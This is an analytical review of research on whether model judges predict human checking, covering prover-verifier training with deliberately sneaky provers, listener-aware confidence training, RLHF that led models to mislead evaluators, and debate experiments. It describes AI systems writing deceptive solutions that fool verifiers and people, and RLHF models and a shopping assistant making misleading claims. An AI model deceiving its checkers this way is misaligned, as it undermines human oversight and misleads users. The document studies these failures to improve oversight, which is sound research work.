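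The verifier also gave a high score to an even stranger solution from early in round 1. The problem asks how many glasses of lemonade Alex has left after making 120 and selling 60% of them. The solution contains speculation about why Alex is selling lemonade and whether his relatives have pressured him, but not the answer, 48. Few people would accept this solution, so the verifier evidently made some errors that most people wouldn't, at least in the early rounds.

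### A verifier as large as the prover

In the pilot, Kirchner and colleagues also found that a helpful prover trained against a verifier of its own size became good at solving problems. But people had trouble judging its solutions, even though one might have expected a more capable verifier to lead to better explanations.

A large verifier may be able to solve a grade-school problem itself, compare its answer with the prover's, and largely ignore the steps. Training would then put little pressure on the prover to make them clear, and the method's assumption that the verifier needs the prover's help would fail. Another possibility, suggested by Kirchner and colleagues, is that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, which makes it harder for the verifier to become robust. They also said their training settings might have been wrong for a verifier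 of that size.

The comparison with smaller verifiers is loose. The plot shows the median accuracy of the pilot's contractors for the large verifier, but the average accuracy of different people, in the main experiment, for the verifier a thousandth of the prover's size. The pilot's contractors had more time, so the time limit doesn't explain why they struggled. The researchers judged from their own reading of the solutions, including the one with the 385-dollar answer, that the smallest verifier, a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, also led to poor legibility. They didn't test this with contractors.

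The evidence from people therefore covers only two verifier sizes, a thousandth of the prover's size and equal to it. This gap matters because sizes in between resisted attack well. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to fool verifiers from each round, and none succeeded within 8,000 steps against a hundredth-size verifier from any round after round 0. Thousandth-size verifiers remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. People should find solutions trained against the hundredth-size verifier easier to judge than those trained against the thousandth-size one if a verifier that is harder to fool also forces clearer writing, but they might find them harder if the larger verifier resists attack by solving problems itself.

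Research on reading comprehension suggests that mid-ability models may make the most human-like mistakes. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested models on seven kinds of sentence that people tend to misread. The models' errors resembled people's when the models were neither too weak nor too strong. This is partly true almost by definition, because a model that gets everything wrong, or everything right, does no worse on the difficult sentences than on the easy ones. A verifier that fails on nearly all solutions, or on almost none, would likewise give the prover little information about which steps a person would find hard.

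A model's size matters less when it only reads existing text. When Roytburg and colleagues ranked reasoning models, two small readers' rankings had a correlation of about 0.90, and slightly stronger readers gave similar rankings. If the same is true of verifiers, their size may affect legibility mainly through what the prover learns to exploit during training, and less through what each verifier can follow.

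### Whether people and models find the same errors hard

The pilot's main result surprised Kirchner and colleagues, who took it to mean that errors that are harder for small verifiers to detect are also harder for people to detect. If the fall in accuracy was real, it supports this in a general way. The prover learned to fool a sequence of better-trained verifiers, and its solutions apparently became more misleading to people too, even though it was not rewarded for fooling them.

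But this trend could appear even if people and verifiers shared no particular weakness. A better verifier rejects solutions with several blunders, so the prover has to write solutions with fewer. Almost any checker would find those harder to judge, even one whose remaining mistakes were nothing like the verifier's. So the trend is weak evidence that the verifier can predict which individual solutions will mislead a person.

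A control condition like the one in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) would give better evidence. The researchers altered pictures slightly so that ten image-recognition networks would mistake a cat for a dog, for example, and showed them to 38 people for around 63 milliseconds each. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. The alterations might simply have made the pictures harder to see, so the researchers also turned each alteration upside down before adding it to its picture. The upside-down versions hardly affected the networks they were tested on, and people made fewer mistakes on them than on the versions with upright alterations. This means the specific pattern that misled the networks also misled people, and their mistakes were not just due to a loss of quality.

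The pilot included no comparable test. Such a test would pair each sneaky solution that fooled the verifier with a wrong solution that didn't, matched for length and for the number and type of errors. If people accepted more of the solutions that had fooled the verifier, that would suggest that people and the verifier share a weakness.

The image experiment also gives reasons to expect limited transfer from models to people. Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, and gave each network a layer that blurred the picture as the human eye does. They suspected that both steps were important for fooling people. The sneaky prover tried to fool one verifier at a time, and that verifier was not modified to process text more as a person does. The altered pictures also generally failed to fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

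Even with images, apparent agreement between people and networks can come from how the experiment is set up. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement depended on which images the researchers picked, which answers participants could choose from, how the images were made and what the network was trained on. When the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

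There is some direct evidence that people and models struggle with the same type of error in written reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and six models that can process images on reasoning about a picture into which the researchers had introduced errors. Omissions were the hardest type of error for people and for all the models, probably because an omission, unlike a contradiction or an invented detail, gives the reader nothing to point to. Kim and Lee's sneaky translator used such an omission when it left out the final addition in the library problem. But people and models could both find omissions hardest and still miss quite different ones.

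Whether people and models find the same tasks hard seems to depend on how the model was trained. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), people and models answered questions about deliberately obscured computer code. Across tasks, human and model accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.47 for small and medium-sized models trained for reasoning, and close to zero for models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions. The verifier in the OpenAI experiment was only lightly fine-tuned on mathematics and trained on correctness labels, so it isn't clear which group it would resemble. The 2026 study also tested understanding of code, which is a different task from judging a finished solution.

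### The verifier learned from the deceptions and the people did not

The fall in accuracy also means that people became easier to deceive. Unlike the verifier, the contractors were not trained on each round's deceptions, so a trick that no longer fooled the verifier could still fool them.

According to OpenAI, training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier with wrong solutions. If the pilot is right, that is also when the prover is best at deceiving people. Soundness therefore rose for the verifier but fell for the human checkers, and a developer who measured only the verifier's would have missed the decline. Kirchner and colleagues include resistance to deception in their definition of legibility, so the pilot counts against the claim that the training improved legibility, at least where deception is possible.

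This matters less if the deployed model always plays the helpful role. But the same model plays both roles, so releasing the helpful prover also releases whatever the sneaky one has learned, and someone could bring it out with the right prompt. A model with its own reasons to deceive is more worrying, and checkability training is partly meant to protect against such models. False acceptance also rises after training on human preferences, so the problem is not unique to this method.

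To see how much a rise in false acceptance could matter, suppose a model produces 1,000 solutions, 900 correct and 100 sneaky, and people accept 90% of the correct ones.

| | Earlier round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 810 | 810 |
| False acceptance rate for sneaky solutions | 20% | 35% |
| Sneaky solutions accepted | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong share of all accepted solutions | 2.4% | 4.1% |
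| Overall accuracy of the checkers | 89% | 87.5% |

Overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, but the share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises by about 70%. Clearer writing from the helpful prover could do little to make up for this, because even if people accepted every correct solution, 3.7% of the solutions they accepted in the later round would be wrong.

A rise in false acceptance can have two different causes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, pointed out that people can detect fewer targets either because they have become worse at telling targets from everything else or because they have become less willing to report one. In a review of research on long monitoring tasks, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that much of the usual decline is of the second kind. The standard way to separate the two is to calculate sensitivity,

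d′ = z(share of wrong solutions rejected) − z(share of correct solutions rejected),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. In the earlier round of the example, people reject 80% of the sneaky solutions and 10% of the correct ones, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. If they later reject 65% and still reject 10% of the correct ones, d′ falls to about 1.7, and they have become worse at telling the two apart. If they reject 65% and only 4% of the correct ones, d′ is still about 2.1. They can tell correct from wrong as well as before but have become more trusting.

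The two causes need different remedies. Warning people to be more suspicious might be enough if they had become too trusting, although they would then reject more correct solutions. If they could no longer see the errors, they would need more time, training on examples of the deceptions, or help from another checker. Accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions can't be used to determine which cause was responsible, because most of those solutions were wrong and there is almost no information about how often the same people rejected correct ones.

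## Answers trained on a simulated listener and tested on people

Many answers come with no reasoning to check, so someone who asks a trivia question without knowing the answer can only judge how sure the reply sounds. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained language models to sound sure when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. The training relied on a model judge, and people then judged the resulting answers. The study is therefore a second direct test of whether the benefits of such training transfer to people, after OpenAI's study, which found that checkability training kept solutions easy for people to judge.

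LACIE stands for "Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence". Explicit signs of confidence include statements such as "I'm 100% sure". Implicit ones include an authoritative tone, extra detail, and a story about where the speaker learned the fact.

### The speaker and the listener

The game has two players, a speaker that answers questions and a listener that accepts or rejects the answers. Both were Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model, when the researchers generated the training data:

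1. The speaker answers each of 10,000 general-knowledge questions ten times. Its prompt asks for one or two sentences that reflect how confident it is and why.
2. The researchers extract the short answer from each response and compare it with the known one.
3. The listener reads the response with the answer blanked out. Its prompt tells it to pretend it knows nothing about the world and to accept whatever sounds confident.
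4. A program pairs responses to the same question and marks one of each pair as preferred, using the ranking below.
5. Training widens the gap between the speaker's probability of writing the preferred response and its probability of writing the other one.

The blanking in step 3 was necessary because without it the listener accepted most answers produced by the same model, despite being instructed to ignore its background knowledge.

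| Outcome | Rank in training | Points in the later human test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, accepted | Joint best | +1 |
| Wrong answer, rejected | Joint best | +1 |
| Correct answer, rejected | Third | −0.5 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | Worst | −1 |

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who was the first prime minister of Australia?" One response correctly names Edmund Barton, with high confidence. Another names Alfred Deakin, and the speaker claims to have read this. If the listener accepts both, they form a training pair in which the Barton response is preferred. A third response names Barton with 25% confidence. If the listener rejects it, it ranks below the confident Barton response but above the confident Deakin one.

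The ranking also places an unsure wrong answer above an unsure right one, because the listener was correct to reject the wrong one. A fifth of the 13,785 training pairs were of this kind. They did no obvious harm, since the trained model was right on 60% of the questions it attempted, about the same as before training.

### Five annotators and a hundred questions

The human test compared the original Mistral-7B with the LACIE-trained version on 100 questions, half of which the original model had answered correctly. Five people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged the 200 answers. The instructions described the task as a trivia game and the answers as a teammate's. The annotators accepted or rejected each answer, rated how strongly they felt about the decision, and said how well they knew the answer themselves.

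They saw the points in the table above, although their pay didn't depend on their score. They were not allowed to look anything up, and the instructions told them to reject an answer that was less than 50% likely to be right. (The points imply a slightly stricter rule. If p is the chance that an answer is right, accepting it earns 2p − 1 on average and rejecting it earns 1 − 1.5p, so accepting pays only when p is above 57%.)

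The researchers excluded answers that the annotators already knew, which left 79 from the original model and 78 from the trained one. These totals follow from the published counts.

| | Original model | LACIE-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Correct share of accepted answers | 49% | 64% |

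The fall from 32 to 17 is the 47% reduction that the abstract reports. People still accepted most of the correct answers, so greater suspicion alone does not explain the fall. Their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, measured by d′, rose from about 0.3 to 1.1.

The reduction was statistically significant at the 5% level on McNemar's test, which compares matched pairs (here, the two models' answers to the same question). But the sample is small. If we treat the judgements as independent, the false acceptance rate fell by between 15 and 55 percentage points, and the acceptance rate for correct answers could have fallen by as much as 20 points or risen by as much as 15. With only five annotators, one unusually trusting person could also have noticeably changed the totals.

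The listener model's results were similar to people's for wrong answers but not for correct ones. On 1,000 test questions, it accepted 56% fewer wrong answers after training, but also 32% fewer correct ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took this to mean that the training helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject more correct ones. That may be right, but the listener's acceptance rate for correct answers fell by 21 points, which is only just outside the range compatible with the human data.

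### How much of the effect is "I don't know"

Some of the trained model's responses contained no answer, which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues called abstentions. When asked which US number one came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, for example, the model replied that it wasn't familiar with her work and asked for more information about the album. None of the training examples was an abstention, yet training raised the abstention rate on the 1,000 test questions from under 1% to 25%. The model mostly abstained when it should have, since the original model answered only 33% of those questions correctly, compared with 62% of the rest.

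The researchers did not report how many answers in the human test were abstentions or how they scored them. They can't have dropped the abstentions, because the judged and excluded answers add up to 100 for each model. An abstention presumably counted as a wrong answer, so rejecting it counted as a correct judgment.

That would make part of the improvement easy to achieve, since people can reject a response with no answer in it without paying close attention to tone. The table shows what the results would mean for different numbers of abstentions among the trained model's 41 wrong answers, assuming people rejected every abstention.

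| Abstentions | Wrong answers actually offered | Of these, accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 17 (41%) |
| 10 | 31 | 17 (55%) |
| 20 | 21 | 17 (81%) |

The 25% rate would give about twenty for 78 answers. Abstentions would then explain the whole effect, because people accepted 76% of the original model's wrong answers and would have accepted 81% of the trained model's.

The 47% figure probably overstates how much people responded to the model's hedging. In the automatic test, the model lost some correct answers by abstaining on a quarter of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 55% to 45%. In the human test, however, both models had 37 correct answers. When the researchers sorted 100 responses by hand, without knowing which model had written them, they found more hedging on wrong answers and several abstentions. One hedged response identifies a Michelle Pfeiffer film as "a Batman movie"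 but adds that this is a low-confidence guess. Hedges like this probably did have some effect on people.

Abstaining helps the person asking, because no answer is better than a confident wrong one, but it isn't evidence that the listener model predicted how people would read an answer.

### Agreement that the test encouraged

Several features of the test made the annotators more like the listener. They worked under the same ranking of outcomes, and the exclusions removed answers they could judge from their own knowledge. To take part, they also had to get all four items right on a qualification test, in which two answers were confident and two were clearly unsure. Two of the questions were so obscure that an annotator could hardly have known whether to accept the answers except by their tone. Later attention checks used similar items.

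This screening is a reasonable way to find people who understand the task, but it also excludes anyone who distrusts a confident stranger or doesn't mind hedged answers. The results therefore apply to readers who already treat confidence as a reason to believe an answer. Other readers might have benefited less.

The human test also didn't include a model trained for correctness without a listener, so it couldn't show whether the listener was needed. The researchers had trained such a model, a version of Mistral-7B that learned to prefer correct answers to wrong ones, but no annotators saw its answers. In the automatic test, the listener model accepted 250 wrong answers from the original model, 139 from this version and 109 from the LACIE version, so most of the reduction came without listener-aware training. The listener model also rejected 286 correct answers from the version trained only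 for correctness, against 173 from the LACIE version, so listener-aware training mainly improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. We don't know whether people would have noticed the difference between the two versions.

### Readers who give probabilities

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) also trained a model on a simulated reader and then tested it on people. Their model, based on Llama 2 7B, writes a paragraph that states how likely its claims are to be true. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who rely on its text make calibrated forecasts, meaning that answers they give a 70% chance are right about 70% of the time.

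During training, a surrogate reader takes the paragraph and a related question, lists the possible answers, and gives each a probability. The main part of the reward is

R = log f(x, z)_y,

where x is the question, z is the paragraph, and f(x, z)_y is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer y. Asked about the classic book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples, the trained model gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%. A reader who copies those numbers earns the model log 0.75, or −0.29, because *Treasure Island* is correct. Had the other book been correct, the reward would have been −1.90.

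The logarithmic reward penalises exaggeration. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model's favourite is right 75% of the time. If the model leads the reader to give that answer a probability of 75%, its average reward is about −0.56. If it leads the reader to 99%, the average drops to about −1.16, because the reward is very low in the 25% of cases where the favourite is wrong. The LACIE listener only accepts or rejects an answer, so training gives the speaker no comparable incentive to distinguish 75% from 99% once both sound confident enough to accept.

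People made better-calibrated and at least equally accurate forecasts from this model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained for factual accuracy. The LACIE human test left out this kind of comparison. Band and colleagues also found that human forecasts agreed closely with those of a simulated reader, which is stronger evidence for using a model in place of a person than two similar averages would be.

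However, the task made it easy for human and simulated readers to agree. Band and colleagues told both to ignore what they already knew, and many of the paragraphs stated plain percentages, such as "a 75% chance", which almost any competent reader will turn into 75%. They acknowledged this and suggested that future work look at whether people and models interpret vaguer phrases the same way.

Both studies date from 2024, and their human tests used models with about 7 billion parameters. It isn't clear whether anyone has since tested listener-aware training on people. Some later work gets its training signal from the model instead of a listener. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry et al., 2025) trains models to express their own measured confidence in words. *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*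 bases a model's confidence on how consistently it answers, then adjusts that confidence with a small number of correctness labels.

### Signalling confidence and giving reasons

In both 2024 experiments, training tied a confident tone to correctness, so the speaker's tone became better evidence that an answer was right. Readers could use that evidence without checking any reasons. The LACIE listener was designed not to see the name in a response, so changing "Edmund Barton" to "Alfred Deakin" should not have affected its judgment. A verifier of mathematical solutions would be useless if it ignored a change from 45 to 36.

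Some details help readers check an answer only if they can look them up. Suppose the speaker says the answer is Barton because he took office on 1 January 1901, when the Australian colonies federated. Someone with an encyclopaedia can check the date, but the annotators were not allowed to, so for them it could only make the speaker sound well informed. The trained model gave slightly more detail with its correct answers, but it also gave reasons like "Pearl Harbor. Duh." for choosing December as the month of the attack. Both before and after training, models invented personal histories, such as having read about an event at school. These stories are false even when the answer is right, and the training does not penalise that.

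The results therefore support using a small model to predict when people will trust an answer, at least for readers who judge answers by how confident they sound. They provide little evidence about whether it can also predict which errors people will catch, because recognising a hedge takes much less skill than finding a wrong step.

Confidence signals have an advantage when readers can't check an answer, as with most of these trivia questions. But the signals are only as accurate as the speaker's estimate of its own reliability, and they depend on its honesty. Neither study included a deceptive speaker. The original Mistral-7B gives some idea of the risk, because it sounded about equally confident whether it was right or wrong, and people accepted 76% of its wrong answers. A deceptive speaker could mislead people more often by sounding most confident when it was wrong. Reversing the LACIE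 preferences would train a model to do this, and the simulated listener would accept the wrong answers because it is instructed to accept whatever sounds confident.

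## Answers trained on a learned reward and checked by people

LACIE and checkability training both used known answers to decide which responses to reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, uses people's approval instead. Developers collect people's judgements of a chatbot's outputs, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the chatbot to score highly with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects people's ability to check the outputs. Evaluators accepted many more wrong answers from the models after RLHF, although the models had barely improved at the tasks.

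### Three substitutes for human approval

One task was to answer reading comprehension questions from a dataset called QuALITY. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and, in this version, two possible answers. The model chose one and wrote an argument for it. The other task was to write Python programs that solve algorithmic coding problems from a dataset called APPS. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

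The researchers ran three kinds of training, each with its own substitute for a human evaluator:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned to imitate people's verdicts on answers and the arguments for them. The people who gave those verdicts had no time limit.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors see replies from two chatbots and vote for the better one.
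- For programming, there were too few human evaluations to train a reward model. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest of the problem's unit tests, which run it on a set input and compare the output with the right one. Otherwise it earned 0.

The programming reward was crude, based on the results of two easy tests, but it predicted people's verdicts better than the program's actual correctness did. Wen and colleagues chose it because the evaluators in a pilot mostly relied on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness and 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

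This is better evidence than anything in the OpenAI study that a stand-in can predict people's judgments of individual answers. But a stand-in that matches people's judgments also reproduces their mistakes, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit those mistakes.

### How a preference reward differs from a verifier

The verifier in checkability training and a reward model trained on preferences can learn from the same formula. Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs mainly by reducing

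loss = −log σ(s(x, a) − s(x, b)),

where x is the problem, a is the solution that should score higher, b is the other solution, s is the score, and σ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as a's score pulls ahead of b's.

The two kinds of training differ in how the researchers choose a, the preferred solution in each pair. Suppose a polished solution has the wrong final answer and a clumsy one has the right answer. A visitor to Chatbot Arena might well vote for the polished solution, and the reward model would then learn to prefer it. In checkability training, the clumsy solution would be preferred because its final answer is right. The task-specific reward model scored answers one at a time instead of in pairs, but it also learned from people's verdicts, including their mistaken ones.

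The reward models and unit tests in the RLHF study did not change during training, as the verifier did, so a model could still exploit at the end a weakness it had found early on. The models were also rewarded for being correct only when the substitute evaluator scored them as correct, unlike the helpful prover.

### More wrong answers accepted

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, the researchers recruited ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements.

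The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. A program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test for the problem, about 34 on average.

These evaluators were probably harder to fool than most users. The researchers started with 45 readers and dropped those who did badly in a practice session, particularly those who simply agreed with the model. They also dropped ten of the original twenty programmers for cheating or carelessness.

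Each task had 250 questions, and nobody judged the same question twice. The evaluators gave their confidence that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. The researchers calculated the false acceptance rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This avoids a flaw in the OpenAI study, where the set of problems changed as the prover improved.

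| Reward | False acceptance rate | Evaluators' error rate | Change in approval | Estimated change in acceptance of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific, reading | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points | −10 points |
| General, reading | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points | +2 points |
| Two unit tests, programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points | about 0 |

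The abstract reports that false acceptance rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increase was about 60% in both cases.

The last column is estimated from the two before it. If half the answers are correct and that share stays the same, the change in acceptance of correct answers equals the change in approval minus the change in the error rate. The reading models were right about half the time. For programming, the estimate assumes that about 35% of programs were correct.

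If the estimates are roughly right, the evaluators became worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not simply more trusting. They accepted many more wrong outputs but hardly any more correct ones. When they judged outputs from the model trained with the task-specific reward, they made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin.

The size of the increase is uncertain because each false acceptance rate is based on about 100 wrong outputs. With one judgement per output, a rise of 24 points would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The direction is more certain, since error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, although the programming result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

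Readers used the full three minutes before and after the training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. In one published example, the original program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the first test that an evaluator tried. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests but all of the evaluator's tests.

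### A dispute about the reading experiments

Wen and colleagues presented their training as ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. The reward models were not given the passage. They scored an argument from the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they could reward plausibility but could not check the argument against the passage.

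During training, the model saw only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it still had a strong incentive to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting model chose the same answer letter for about 98% of questions.

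They then gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model that could read text of that length, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original study. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts also made a difference.

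Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because people with little time can't check a long text either. This argument has some merit, since the average passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the evaluators had three. But readers of the paper could not easily have known how restricted the set-up was. The passage is not among the reward models' inputs listed in an appendix, and Chandna and colleagues found no mention of the shortened passages. The size of the effect on the reading task should not be taken as typical of RLHF.

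The human results still hold despite the critique. The evaluators could consult the passage, yet they accepted more wrong answers after the training. Training with a reward model that could only assess plausibility had evidently led the model to write arguments that persuaded people who could have checked them. The time limit probably made this easier, because it forced the evaluators to rely partly on plausibility too.

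Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human test, and nobody else appears to have done so by October 2026. They retrained only the reading model with the general reward. They found that the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggested that the length limit encouraged dense code that people find hard to follow, but did not test this by retraining.

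It is therefore unclear whether the corrected training would still make wrong answers more convincing. Even if it did, users might accept fewer wrong answers overall, because a more accurate model gives fewer of them. If a model were right 72% of the time and people accepted 70% of its wrong answers, about 20% of all its answers would be wrong and accepted, compared with about 24% for a model that is right 49% of the time if people accepted 47% of its wrong answers.

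### What might explain the difference from checkability training

After checkability training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had at the start, whereas RLHF lowered evaluators' accuracy by 7 to 16 points. The two studies differed in their training labels, use of an adversary, tasks and time limits, and no study seems to have varied these one at a time with human checkers.

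The best evidence on the effect of label accuracy comes from Wen and colleagues, who also trained models with true correctness as the reward and repeated the human test on 160 of the 250 questions. The models became more accurate, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much less than with the substitute rewards. Since the tasks were the same, the inaccurate rewards probably caused much of the original increase.

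Training on true labels is not enough to keep solutions legible, however, as OpenAI's correctness-only training showed. Results from the reading task hint at the same problem. Training on true correctness improved the answers but not the arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

The effect of adversarial retraining is harder to judge, because people's accuracy did not clearly change in OpenAI's pilot when the prover only had to convince a retrained verifier.

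The newer *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of adversary, but only with model judges. It trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with a fixed, weaker model as the judge. When the judge worked alone, the trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the trained model also had to play a critic who attacked each solution, the judge maintained its performance for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

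An opposing critic can therefore help even without true labels or a retrained judge. But the critic needed a strict word limit, because in early runs it won almost every time by writing at length. The judge decided only whether the final answer was right, so the experiment doesn't show whether the solutions became easier to follow.

The information a judge has may matter as much as how the judge learned. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated customer. When the customer rated the assistant right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. One assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. When the customer first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, both satisfaction and real value improved. People in an online study were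 also more satisfied and made better choices with assistants trained the second way. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims.

Differences between the tasks are probably not the whole explanation, because false acceptance rose for both reading and programming, which people check in very different ways. However, both were harder to check than grade-school mathematics, and a model has more errors to exploit when people already miss many of them. Even before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong on 31% to 43% of outputs, compared with about 17% for OpenAI's contractors on the starting model's solutions.

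The time limits were 4 to 13 times as long as OpenAI's 45 seconds, so having less time can't explain why these evaluators did worse. Their performance probably depends on how much of the necessary checking they can finish. Three minutes is enough to check most grade-school solutions line by line, but only enough to read about a fifth of an average QuALITY passage.

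## Debates judged by models and by people

Some studies of debate give model judges and human judges the same questions and procedures, so they can test whether one is a good substitute for the other. In a debate, two language models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears from no opponent.

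### Stories that the judges could not read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, the reading comprehension dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judges could not. Most of the stories were science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s, which few judges would have known. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

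A debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time. Consultants could write 300 words, so that judges read about the same amount in both formats. Debaters and consultants could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

The researchers did not train the debaters, but they did select arguments for persuasiveness. For each turn, a debater generated 16 arguments. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, evaluated each one alongside a dummy reply that only claimed the other answer was better. The argument that made GPT-4-Turbo most likely to choose the debater's answer went into the transcript. A model judge had therefore helped shape the text that people later judged, as in checkability training, but here the selection favored persuasive arguments whether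 or not the answer was right.

Model judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, because selecting for persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants made the verdicts less accurate, because the selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones.

For the human test, the researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21, chosen for agreeing with each other and explaining their verdicts well. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions over four weeks, without learning whether they were right. They had far more time than OpenAI's contractors. Across the project, people spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each.

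| Help available to the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). The figure for people without help comes from 480 judgements on a different set of 24 questions, so the gain over no help is less exact. The sample of 47 questions for the models is small, but debate also beat consultancy for every model judge on a larger set of 400.

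### The ranking carried over and the levels did not

Both models and people judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy, so a researcher who had only the model results would have chosen the better method for people. However, the researcher would have underestimated people's accuracy with both methods. Models got about one debate in four wrong, compared with about one in eight for people. With consultancy, models did barely better than guessing, while people were right 78% of the time.

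The size of the advantage also differed, with debate beating consultancy by 22 percentage points for models and 10 for people. Debate roughly halved the error rate in both cases (from 46% to 24% for models and from 22% to 12% for people). That similarity may be a coincidence, because consultancy cut people's errors by 45% compared with no help, but models' errors by only 12%.

Agreement on the ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems. A judge with neither the story nor any help was almost certain to come last, so only the comparison between debate and consultancy was in real doubt. Debate has a fairly strong advantage in that comparison, because a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicts it.

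Model judges were a poorer guide to finer comparisons. Letting people question the debaters did not change how accurately they judged, but model judges became less accurate when a model asked the questions. The ranking of individual debaters by model judges also matched people's results only roughly. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, based on how often they persuaded model judges. The version of GPT-4-Turbo used in the main test scored 141, a version of Claude 2.1 scored 79, and a version of GPT-3.5 scored −60. People judged debates less accurately with the two weaker debaters, as the ratings would suggest. But their accuracy was very similar for those two, although a gap of 139 points implies that Claude should win about 69% of debates against GPT-3.5. The researchers concluded that different things persuade people and models. This test used only 519 judgements,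 on another set of questions, so it could have missed a modest difference.

A developer can use model judges' rankings to choose between two training methods, provided that people would rank the methods in the same order. But the rankings can't establish that people will accept fewer than, say, 10% of a model's wrong solutions, because they don't show how high the false acceptance rate is.

Accuracy also depends on which people judge. The 21 judges in this study were a selected group who had practised the task for weeks, at $35 an hour. Their 12-point lead over the models might have been smaller if they had been newcomers.

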